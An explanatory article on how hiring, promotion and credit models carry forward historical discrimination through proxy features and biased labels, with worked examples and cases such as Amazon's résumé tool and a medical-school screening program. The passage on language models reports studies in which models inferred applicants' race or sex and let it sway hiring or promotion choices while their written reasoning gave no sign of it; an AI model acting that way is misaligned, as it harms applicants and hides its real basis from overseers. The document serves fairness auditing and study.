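# Proxy variables and historical bias in hiring, promotion and credit tools, and what fairness audits can detect

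## How hiring, promotion and credit tools learn from past records

Many employers and lenders use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, promote or lend to. Developers build these models from records of past applicants whom recruiters accepted or rejected, employees whom managers rated, and borrowers who repaid or fell behind. A model turns a new person's details into a score, which the organisation acts on. Because the records reflect earlier human decisions, a model can carry old discrimination forward even after the developer has deleted race, sex and age from the data. Fairness auditors check for this by comparing the tool's selections or mistakes across groups, sending it made-up applications or examining the model itself.

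### From the record to the decision

The Brookings Institution policy paper *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* divides hiring into four stages: sourcing candidates, screening them, interviewing and final selection. Screening is the main filter, and vendors have done most of their development work on it. A typical screening tool reads résumés.

To build such a tool, the developer starts with a table in which each row is a past applicant or employee. Most columns hold features, the information the model takes as input, such as years of experience, degree subject, or whether the words "product manager" appear. Features can also come from outside a résumé. The vendor Pymetrics, for example, had applicants play custom-built games and scored them on traits such as decisiveness from the way they played. Another column holds the label, the recorded outcome the model has to predict,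 such as "hired", "rated highly", or a sales figure.

The next step is fitting. The developer chooses a type of formula, and software adjusts it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest types, each feature x has a weight w, and the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

The model's score always lies between 0 and 1, and the organisation treats it as the probability of a good outcome. An algorithm sets the model's weights from past records. If past employees with "increased revenue" on their résumés earned high ratings more often than otherwise similar colleagues, the phrase gets a positive weight, whatever the reason for the pattern.

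A decision tree sorts people in past records into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. It then scores a new person by the share of good outcomes in the group that matches their answers. If 30 of the 40 earlier applicants in a group had the label "suitable", every new applicant who falls into that group scores 0.75. Models built from decision trees are the usual choice for credit scoring among the 13 European banks described in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's large banks.

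Once the model has scored the new applicants, the organisation needs a rule for deciding who advances. With a cutoff, everyone who scores above, say, 0.6 advances, however many people that is. With a ranking, the recruiter takes, say, the top 50, so a score that succeeds one month can fail the next. A person typically makes the final hiring decision, but, as the Brookings Institution notes, they choose from a pool that the tool has already narrowed and ranked. A recruiter who never opens the lowest-ranked files cannot correct mistakes in how the tool scored them.

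Lenders vary in how much they leave to the model. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which is based on 13 banks' own accounts, staff make most credit decisions with the model's help, while small retail loans often go through automatically. The banks also disagreed about what human involvement means, and some took it to mean only explaining the decision to a customer who asked. None of them lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so it continues to apply the patterns from its training period until someone retrains it.

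### What the models predict

A hiring model predicts whether an applicant would be a good employee. A promotion model predicts whether a current employee would do well in a more senior post, generally from appraisals or the careers of employees promoted earlier. A credit model predicts whether a borrower will repay, usually by estimating the probability of default within a fixed period.

In credit, the label a model learns to predict, such as a missed payment, is at least close to what the lender cares about. A missed payment is a recorded fact, even if bad luck or the terms of the loan contributed to it. Employers rarely have a direct measure of how good someone is at a job, so they use a stand-in target, a measurable outcome that takes the place of the quality they are after. The most common is a manager's rating. Ratings are subjective, and the Brookings Institution points out that a model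 may predict them very accurately, and pass the usual accuracy checks, while reproducing any prejudice in them. Even sales figures, which seem more objective, depend on which clients and territories a manager assigns.

A large language model can rank job applicants without processing any of the firm's past records. Its developer trains it on a large body of general text and then on examples of good answers, and a recruiter gives it a job description and résumés and asks for a shortlist. An auditor then has no labels from the firm to inspect, and any association the model makes between kinds of people and kinds of jobs comes from its general training. A firm can also combine this approach with the older one by training a language model further on its own files or using its output as one feature in an ordinary model. In lending, the older methods still dominated in 2025. None of the banks in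 the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, and they gave development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness as reasons.

### How widely organisations use them

The best recent figures on AI in hiring come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, a US-based professional body for human resources staff, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in human resources, and 27% in organisations that used it for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also handle more applications, so the share of job-seekers who encounter such a tool is probably higher than the share of employers that use one.

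These numbers have limitations. "Recruiting" includes scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, neither of which involves scoring anybody. SHRM also gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and it did not weight the answers to match employers at large. For audits, the survey's most revealing result may be that 56% of respondents said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

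The use of promotion tools is harder to measure because the large surveys do not cover promotion separately. The closest evidence comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's work on "algorithmic management", which *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines as software, with or without AI, that takes over some or all of a human manager's tasks. In a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, the OECD found that about 90% of those in the United States worked for firms with software for evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 35%, and the figure for Japan was 11%. Evaluation here means setting targets, rewarding or penalising performance and keeping leaderboards, so the American figure does not measure automated promotion. It does suggest that software already helps to produce the performance records from which a promotion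 model would learn. SHRM lists talent management, which usually includes promotion and succession planning, among the areas where organisations have adopted AI least.

Surveys find high AI adoption in finance, but they count AI used for any purpose, so they provide little information about its use in lending. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks deploying AI at 92%. In Britain, the official survey put adoption among financial firms at 86% in 2026 (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026), up from 75% in 2024 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024) and 58% in 2022.

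Far fewer banks use AI for credit scoring specifically. The ECB invited ten that do and described them as about 67% of the large euro-area banks with such a system. That implies about 15 banks, or roughly one in seven of the 110 or so in the ECB's yearly data collection. This figure understates how many lenders score people with a model fitted to past records. Plain logistic regression has been widely used in credit scoring for decades, and Singh and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats it as AI.

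### Protected groups, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. For US employment, the State Bar of California's *Artificial Intelligence and Bias in Recruitment and Hiring* (2026) names three main federal statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over.

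Removing these traits from the data does not remove the other information that correlates with them. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that indicates a person's protected group. The State Bar of California gives postcodes and degree subjects as examples. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, an address is a good indicator of race. Some proxies are also relevant to the job, which makes them difficult to deal with. The Brookings Institution imagines a résumé model that gives extra points for having played lacrosse. Playing a team sport may well be relevant to working in a team, but lacrosse players in the United States also tend to be affluent, white and male, and the weight the model gives the word does not separate teamwork from demographics.

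US law distinguishes two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Examples are using a tool that takes race as an input and marks people down for it, and choosing a postcode filter to keep Black applicants out. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others, which can be unlawful without sufficient justification, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

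The Brookings Institution describes a disparate-impact case as running in stages. First, the applicants show that the procedure selects one group at a markedly lower rate than another, usually less than 80% of the other group's rate as a rule of thumb. The employer can answer that the procedure serves a legitimate business need, for instance because it predicts performance. The applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or procedure that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The doctrine predates machine-learning hiring tools, and a federal initiative to apply civil-rights law to automated hiring ended in 2025.

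Disparate treatment in the past can lead to disparate impact in a model trained on past records. Suppose managers deliberately gave women lower ratings, which is disparate treatment. A developer who later trains a model on those ratings may produce a tool with a disparate impact, even after removing sex from the data and with no ill will, because the ratings still reflect the managers' discrimination.

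### An invented firm

A hypothetical firm has had 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, 200 were qualified for the job. The firm's managers marked every applicant "suitable" or "unsuitable". They marked all 200 qualified applicants from group A "suitable", but only 120 of the 200 from group B. They marked every unqualified applicant "unsuitable".

| | Group A | Group B |
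|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Truly qualified | 200 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Qualified and marked "suitable" | 200 | 120 |
| Qualified but marked "unsuitable" | 0 | 80 |
| Unqualified and marked "unsuitable" | 300 | 300 |
| "Suitable" in the record | 200 (40%) | 120 (24%) |

The firm has only the first and last rows. Its managers' mark is the label, and this is a stand-in target because the firm wants to know who can do the job. Of the 1,000 labels, 920 are correct, but all 80 errors mark qualified people in group B as unsuitable. This is label bias, which means that labels are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group than for another. Unlike most real firms, this one has a label for everybody who applied. An employer that uses later job performance as its label has no labels for the people it never hired.

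The smallest possible decision tree fitted to this record has a single split, on whether the applicant is in group A or group B. It scores every new A at 0.40 and every new B at 0.24, although the two groups contain the same share of qualified people. The fitting has worked correctly, because those are the rates at which the file labels each group "suitable". Few vendors would sell such a tool, because using the group as an input is disparate treatment. The Brookings Institution paper draws on a study of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, who typically dealt with that risk by keeping race and sex out of their models' inputs. If the invented firm did the same, it would delete the group column but leave the 80 wrong labels in place.

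## How other details reveal a group that was removed from the data

After deleting the group column, the invented firm's developer fits a new model to the same 1,000 rows. The labels have not changed, so 40% of group A and 24% of group B are still labelled "suitable". How much of that 16-point gap reappears in the new scores depends on how much the remaining columns reveal about each person's group.

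Computer scientists use the terms "fairness through unawareness" and "fairness through blindness" for the idea that deleting group membership from the data is enough to make a tool fair. Few of them accept it, because data often contain the same information more than once, which is called redundant encoding. Someone who removes the sex column can still work out sex from the other columns. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines discrimination by redundant encoding narrowly, as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is essentially equivalent in practice. It gives the example of a gay man's Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for his sex and the sex he is interested in does little to hide that he is gay, because an informal study predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends.

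Redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, is an older form of proxy discrimination. Dwork and colleagues add that a lender can redline a protected group by cutting off an area where the group's share is higher than in the population, even if the group is not a majority there. Proxy discrimination can also happen without anyone intending it or noticing that other details encode the group. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, describe such discrimination as almost always an unintended result of how an organisation uses an algorithm.

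*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses "redundant encodings" more loosely, to mean any way of predicting a protected trait from other features. This looser sense is more useful for hiring and credit, where few features match a group exactly but many correlate with membership in one.

### How much of the gap returns

Suppose the firm's file contains one other detail, such as an address north of the river. It has nothing to do with qualification, and the managers ignored it, but 80% of group A have such an address, compared with 20% of group B.

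| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the detail | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, marked "suitable" | 160 | 24 | 184 (36.8%) |
| Lack the detail | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, marked "suitable" | 40 | 96 | 136 (27.2%) |

A model with this detail as its only input scores everyone who has it at 36.8% and everyone else at 27.2%. The average score is then 34.88% in group A and 29.12% in group B. This difference of 5.76 points is 36% of the original 16-point gap, and the model reproduces it with an address as its only information about group.

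The general rule is short. Let a share p of group A and a share 1 − p of group B have the detail. The scores of people with and without it then differ by (2p − 1) times the recorded gap. The groups also differ by 2p − 1 in how many of their members have it, so the fraction of the gap that returns is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

At p = 0.5 the detail reveals nothing about the group, and none of the gap returns. At p = 0.95 about 13 of the 16 points return, or 81% of the gap.

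Average scores can understate the damage because the firm acts on a cutoff. If it advances everyone who scores above 0.30, it advances everyone north of the river and nobody else. That is 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a far wider gap than the managers produced. The 500 people who advance include 200 who are qualified, the same number the firm could expect if it chose 500 people at random. Judged against the managers' marks, though, the model appears useful, because the managers marked 36.8% of those who advance as "suitable" and only 27.2% of the rest.

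Real files have dozens of columns, and weak hints add up. If the firm has five details instead of one, each with the same 80–20 split and independent of the others within a group, a model that scores every combination at its recorded rate restores 81% of the gap. That is about as much as a single detail at p = 0.95. Someone could guess a person's group correctly 94% of the time just by checking whether the person has at least three of the five. Real details overlap (address, school and first job often give the same information), so each extra column usually adds less than in this calculation. Still, because details combine, looking through a list of features one at a time for a suspicious one is a poor check.

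### Why weight moves to the remaining features

Statisticians have a standard result for what happens when an analyst leaves a relevant variable out of a model. Let y be the label, x a feature, and s the group, with s = 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Suppose the labels follow

$$y = a + bx + cs + e$$

where e is the part that neither x nor s explains, and is uncorrelated with both. Here b is the difference x makes among people of the same group, and c is the difference the group makes among people with the same x. Now drop s and fit a straight line to x alone. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and putting the equation for y into it gives

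$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

So the estimated effect of x is its own effect, b, plus part of the group's effect. The extra term is zero only if the group makes no difference to the labels once x is known, or if x is unrelated to the group.

For the invented firm, b is 0 and c is 0.16. The covariance between having the detail and belonging to group A is 0.15, the variance of the detail is 0.25, and their ratio is 0.6. The slope is therefore 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, which is the 9.6-point difference between the scores of 36.8% and 27.2%. The formula is exact for linear regression. With many features, logistic regression and decision trees have no formula this simple, but the fitting procedure still favors any information that helps match the labels, including information about group membership.

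Deleting the group column, s, also makes the problem harder to see. A developer without s gets a slope of 0.096 on the address and cannot tell whether the address matters in itself or only as a sign of group. With s in the fitting data, that slope falls to zero, which shows that the address matters only as a sign of group. An employer that refuses on principle to record sex or race cannot make this comparison.

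### Measuring how strongly features reveal a group

The most direct way to measure the strength of proxies is to train a second model to predict each person's group from the same features the hiring or credit model uses. If its predictions are accurate, the features contain information about the group, even if no column names it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) do this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* and report the second model's AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of one group than to a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means the model separates the groups perfectly. In the invented firm, address alone has an AUC of 0.80, because a yes-or-no detail that is true of a share p of one group and 1 − p of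 the other has an AUC of p.

Ceccon and colleagues measured eight combinations of a dataset and a protected trait. In Adult, a set of income records, the other features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 and marital status with an AUC of 0.99. In the German credit data, they predicted whether a loan applicant was over 25 with an AUC of 0.79. Race was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.68 in Folktables, a set of employment records, and 0.69 in the criminal-justice dataset Compas. An employer's or lender's own data could give higher or lower AUCs than these standard research benchmarks. How much deleting a protected trait hides depends on the trait and the dataset.

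The AUC measures what a model could learn about the group, not what it has learned. If the invented firm's managers had marked both groups fairly, the recorded gap would be zero and the model would give the address no weight, however well it revealed the group. Ceccon and colleagues found in experiments that strong proxies were most damaging when combined with biased labels. A high AUC is a reason to examine the scores, but it does not by itself show that anyone lost out.

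An average can also hide people whose other details reveal their group almost perfectly. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, imagines a university whose applicants give the name of their high school. For the 20% who attended highly segregated schools, the name reveals their race almost with certainty, while for the others it may reveal very little. An AUC for the whole pool combines both sets of applicants, so an auditor would need to check whether the second model is nearly certain about some of them. To train that model, the auditor also needs to know the true group of enough people, and many firms don't have this information.

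### What happens when a developer removes the obvious proxies

The best-known case in hiring is a résumé tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that a team had begun work in 2014 on software that rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

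Amazon's engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but this did not rule out bias from terms they had not found. Reuters also reported that the models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Few reviewers would have thought to list "executed" as a word that reveals sex. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. The case is therefore good evidence of how a model comes to mark women down, but not of how many women missed out on a job because of the tool.

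Prince and Schwarcz (2020) made the general point in their law review article *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that removing the most intuitive proxies leads a model to use less intuitive ones. Under the omitted-variable formula, deleting the word "women's" shifts its share of the group effect to the remaining words that correlate with it. A developer can keep deleting words until a second model can no longer predict sex from the résumé, but this may also remove much of the information about the applicant's work.

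Large language models pose the same problem, and they have no list of features to edit. They read the whole résumé, and their general training has taught them which colleges, clubs and phrases are associated with which groups. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested leading models on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). The models could infer an applicant's demographic group from cues as slight as a college affiliation. This changed their decisions, but their written reasoning showed no sign of it. Where Karvonen and Marks found bias, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, the reverse of what Amazon found. So a language model can still infer an applicant's group after names are removed, but an auditor cannot tell from this alone which group it will disadvantage.

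### Features that also predict the outcome

The address in the invented firm is an easy case because it carries no information about ability, so the developer can drop it without losing anything the firm has a legitimate interest in. Fagan gives a lending example. A bank may not refuse loans because of marital status, but its model uses two innocent-looking features, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Together they explain all the variation in default, half each. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their explanatory power, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced. Fagan's rule for such cases is that a lender should remove a proxy if the model is just as accurate without it, for example because another feature unrelated to marital status predicts default equally well.

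This test, which adds the group to the model and checks whether the feature still predicts the label, is reliable only if the labels are accurate. Suppose the invented firm's managers had noticed addresses after all, and the 80 qualified people they wrongly rejected were all Bs from south of the river. The file would then show 40% of Bs north of the river as "suitable", but only 20% of Bs south of it. The address would still predict the label after the developer added the group to the model, so it would seem relevant even though it had nothing to do with who could do the job.

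Most disputed features both reveal the group and predict something the organisation legitimately wants to know. In the formula, b and the group term are both above zero. Income and existing debt correlate with race in the United States, but they also bear on whether a borrower can repay. Lenders routinely use them, and hardly anyone proposes that they stop. Other features are more contentious. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a firm whose software estimated which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because, like a postcode, it can reveal race. Other companies with similar evidence kept it.

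There is a case for either choice. The employer that keeps commuting distance is using a real pattern, because people with long journeys do leave sooner, whatever their race, and replacing them costs money. But the pattern exists partly because of past discrimination in housing, and an applicant rejected for living too far away is harmed by that discrimination a second time. Statistics cannot settle which choice is right. Barocas and Selbst said there was "no obvious way" to decide how strong a correlation with a protected group should worry anyone, or how relevant a feature must be to excuse it. They describe models of this kind as "too good" because their predictions accurately reflect an unequal world. Such models are hard to address under disparate-impact law because an employer can use their accuracy as a defence.

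Some audits cannot tell whether a feature matters to the job or only reveals a person's group. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests which use only people's groups, the model's predictions and the actual outcomes cannot distinguish between some quite different underlying causes, including ones that most people would judge differently. Both kinds of feature can produce identical figures, so an auditor has to look at the features themselves and judge what role each one plays.

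### A school's default rate as a credit feature

A settlement in Massachusetts concerned a feature of this disputed type. Earnest, a student-loan company, scored refinancing applicants partly on the "cohort default rate" of the college they had attended. This figure, published by the US Department of Education, is the average rate at which a college's borrowers default. Applicants with higher scores got better interest rates. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, the feature made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms.

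A lender has reason to want the default rate at an applicant's college, because colleges differ in what their graduates earn and earnings affect repayment. But the rate describes the applicant's fellow students. Two people with the same salary, debts and payment record would get different scores if one had gone to a college where many others had fallen behind. Where students of different races attend different colleges, the rate also carries information about race, much as a postcode does in redlining.

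The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that Earnest had agreed to pay $2.5 million. Earnest also agreed to keep both the default rate and a ranking of schools out of its current and future models. The company denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement document includes no figure for the size of the racial disparity, so readers cannot tell from it how much the feature mattered.

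Earnest's model was a simple scorecard. People at the company chose its features and weights because they expected them to predict default. A proxy can therefore enter a credit tool without machine learning. Earnest stopped using the college default rate in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. But the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the company never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, dropping the default rate from the new model would not have been enough to remove its influence, because any feature correlated with the applicant's college could help the model reproduce decisions that had depended on that rate.

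### When a more flexible model widens the gap

Racial gaps in a credit model can have causes other than proxies. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on US mortgages, and considered two ways the newer models could affect racial groups differently. One is triangulation, their term for inferring an excluded trait such as race from a combination of the remaining features. The other is flexibility, the ability to fit relationships that a simpler formula misses.

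A more flexible model can give a group worse scores without inferring who belongs to it. If the risk of default rises gently as income falls, and then steeply among the poorest borrowers, a straight-line model understates the risk at the bottom. A flexible model follows the curve and predicts a higher risk there. Any group overrepresented among the poorest borrowers then gets worse scores on average, even if the model gives the same score to everyone with the same income.

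Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. When they put the predictions into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, interest rates grew further apart, both between racial groups and within them. Most of the change came from flexibility and relatively little from triangulation. These rates were simulated, and the balance between the two mechanisms could differ for other loans or richer data. But for these mortgages, a lender that removed every hidden sign of race it found in its features would have left most of the added disparity in place.

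## How biased past judgments become the outcome a model learns

Proxies let a gap in the record back into a tool's scores, but the gap has to be in the record to begin with. In the invented firm it comes from 80 wrong labels, and collecting more data of the same kind would not correct them. Suppose a share q of a group can do the job, and managers wrongly mark a share f of those qualified people "unsuitable". If managers never make the opposite mistake, a model that learns the record perfectly gives the group an average score of

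$$q(1-f)$$

For group B, f is 80 out of 200, or 0.4, so the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, as before. A million applicants marked the same way would still give 0.24, only more precisely.

An organisation can end up with labels like these by recording its past decisions, asking managers for ratings, or choosing an outcome that doesn't measure what it cares about.

### A program that copied its selectors

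St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places a year. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to score the application forms and reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how he analysed how staff made their choices and kept modifying the program to match. By 1979 its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

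The form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, so 60 people would have made up roughly an eighth of the interview list. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a minister's written answer to Parliament, notes that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

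Franglen tuned the program by hand, so it was not machine learning in the modern sense, but it had the same aim of matching past judgments as closely as possible. The correlation of 90–95% showed only that the program's results matched the panel's judgments, though it must have looked like proof that the program worked. A program that treated women and minority applicants fairly would probably have matched those judgments less closely.

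Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected bias that already existed. That may be true on average, but automation can still change which applicants it affects. The school had also hoped the program would remove inconsistencies between members of staff. When people read the forms, an applicant with a foreign-sounding name might have had the luck to get a fair-minded reader. The program applied the same rule to everyone, and many of the staff didn't know what the rule was.

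The discrimination was hard to see from the make-up of the student body. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at the Westminster medical school, so the school with the discriminatory program looked like one of the fairer ones. A developer who trains a résumé model today on the label "invited to interview" is also teaching a program to reproduce past selection decisions, as Franglen did, but with more features and faster software.

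### Ratings of "potential" and women's promotions

Employers often base promotions partly on a manager's forecast of how far someone could go. Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied such forecasts for 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Each year, supervisors scored every employee from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on past performance and on future potential, using a "Nine Box" grid, a common tool in large firms. Supervisors could base the performance score on evidence such as sales targets or stock lost to theft, but they had little formal guidance for scoring potential. The firm did not show employees their scores.

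Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance score, but 28% less likely to get the top potential score and 12% more likely to get the lowest. Potential also counted for more in promotion. Moving from 2 to 3 on potential was associated with a 9.0 percentage point higher chance of promotion each year, compared with 3.2 points for the same step on performance. Each year the chain promoted 12.6% of the men and 11.0% of the women. Differences in potential scores accounted for about half of that gap, and for a third of the gap that remained after Benson and colleagues controlled for performance, age, tenure, race and workplace.

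A lower score is label bias only if it is wrong. Benson and colleagues therefore compared how men and women with the same performance and potential scores in one year did in the next. The women earned higher performance scores and were less likely to leave. The difference in performance scores was small, about 0.03 of a point on the three-point scale according to Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), but accurate forecasts would have left no difference. Managers still gave the same women lower potential scores the following year.

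Two facts count against the idea that managers, who also award the performance scores, simply inflated women's to soften the blow of a low potential score. Employees never saw the scores, so inflating them would have done little for morale. Benson and colleagues also had sales figures for 1,062 workers, a small part of the sample. In this group, women sold more than men relative to goals that the company set centrally, yet managers rated their potential lower. Being good at selling does not, however, prove that someone would be good at running a store.

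Women may also have turned down promotions. The data do not include offers, so Benson and colleagues could only test this indirectly. They still found large gaps for promotions that did not involve moving, and among older employees, for whom childcare is less often a constraint. Their claim that women on the borderline of promotion outperformed borderline men has weaker support. In the appendix, they estimate how promotion changed these employees' next performance score. The estimates are slightly positive for women and slightly negative for men, but neither is precise enough to rule out no effect.

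The gap between men and women in potential scores seems to arise partly because managers used the scores to retain people. Men were more likely to quit after being passed over, managers knew it, and they gave higher scores to employees they considered likely to leave. This accounts for only 12–14% of the gap, so stereotypes about who looks like a leader could explain much of the rest.

People made all of these ratings and promotions without AI, but a developer would use the chain's data to train a promotion model. The choice of label would determine whether the model favored men or women. If the other features revealed sex, a model trained to predict potential scores would rate women lower, and one trained on past promotions would learn the promotion gap. One trained to predict next year's performance would rate women slightly higher than men with the same current scores.

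The potential score helps predict later performance, even among people with the same current performance. When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions that ignored both potential and sex, the gap between men and women almost disappeared, but the people promoted performed worse afterwards on average. Raising the potential scores of top-performing women closed the gap and improved predicted performance. However, that adjustment treats employees differently because of their sex, which raises a disparate treatment concern for American employers, and managers might respond by giving women lower scores to begin with.

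*Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (Kordsmeyer and Speer, 2026), a study of a multinational wholesaler, describes earlier findings on gender differences in appraisals as inconsistent in both direction and size. A developer therefore can't assume that every employer's ratings lean the same way and has to check the firm's own ratings.

### Letting a language model do the rating

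A firm could also replace the manager with a language model. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested whether language models share the known weaknesses of human raters, who tend to be too generous and to crowd their scores around the middle of the scale. The IZA@LISER Network's summary of the research, *AI as the evaluator* (2026), reports that the models were also too generous when the assessment was subjective, but clearly outperformed people when given objective data. A firm with objective data has the least need for a rater's judgment, however, because it could use the data directly as the label.

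Generosity also differs from label bias. Adding half a point to everybody's rating leaves the order of employees unchanged, while adding it to only one group's ratings does not. Separate experiments by David Rozado, described in the Manhattan Institute's *New Report* (2026), tested whether language models treat groups differently in this kind of decision. He had models choose between two people for outcomes such as promotion or layoff, swapped the candidates' gender and ethnicity, and found that this information could influence the choice. A firm that files a language model's judgments as performance records could therefore pass that model's bias on to any model trained on those records.

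Managers may also decide which ratings are recorded. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes how managers who can choose between an algorithm's rating and their own judgment tend to use the algorithm only when it suits them. If managers overruled a fair algorithm more readily for some groups than for others, the recorded ratings would still be biased.

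### When the label measures the wrong thing

A label can be recorded accurately and still mislead if it measures something other than what the organisation wants to know. The clearest measured case comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted each patient's healthcare costs over the coming year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race as an input.

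Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which patients qualified automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health at a given score.

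The two results are consistent because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that practical barriers to getting care, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients may explain the gap. Because the system spent less on Black patients, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate their needs.

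A simulation of the effect on enrolment replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label:

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
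|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the patients at the top of the list, even though all three labels are defensible and a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice. The manufacturer confirmed the original tool's bias on its own data for 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%, with no change to the features or the training method.

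Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but this did little to correct the tool's errors. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%. Recruiters would probably not do much better at catching a hiring tool's mistakes, especially since they have no equivalent of a patient's chart.

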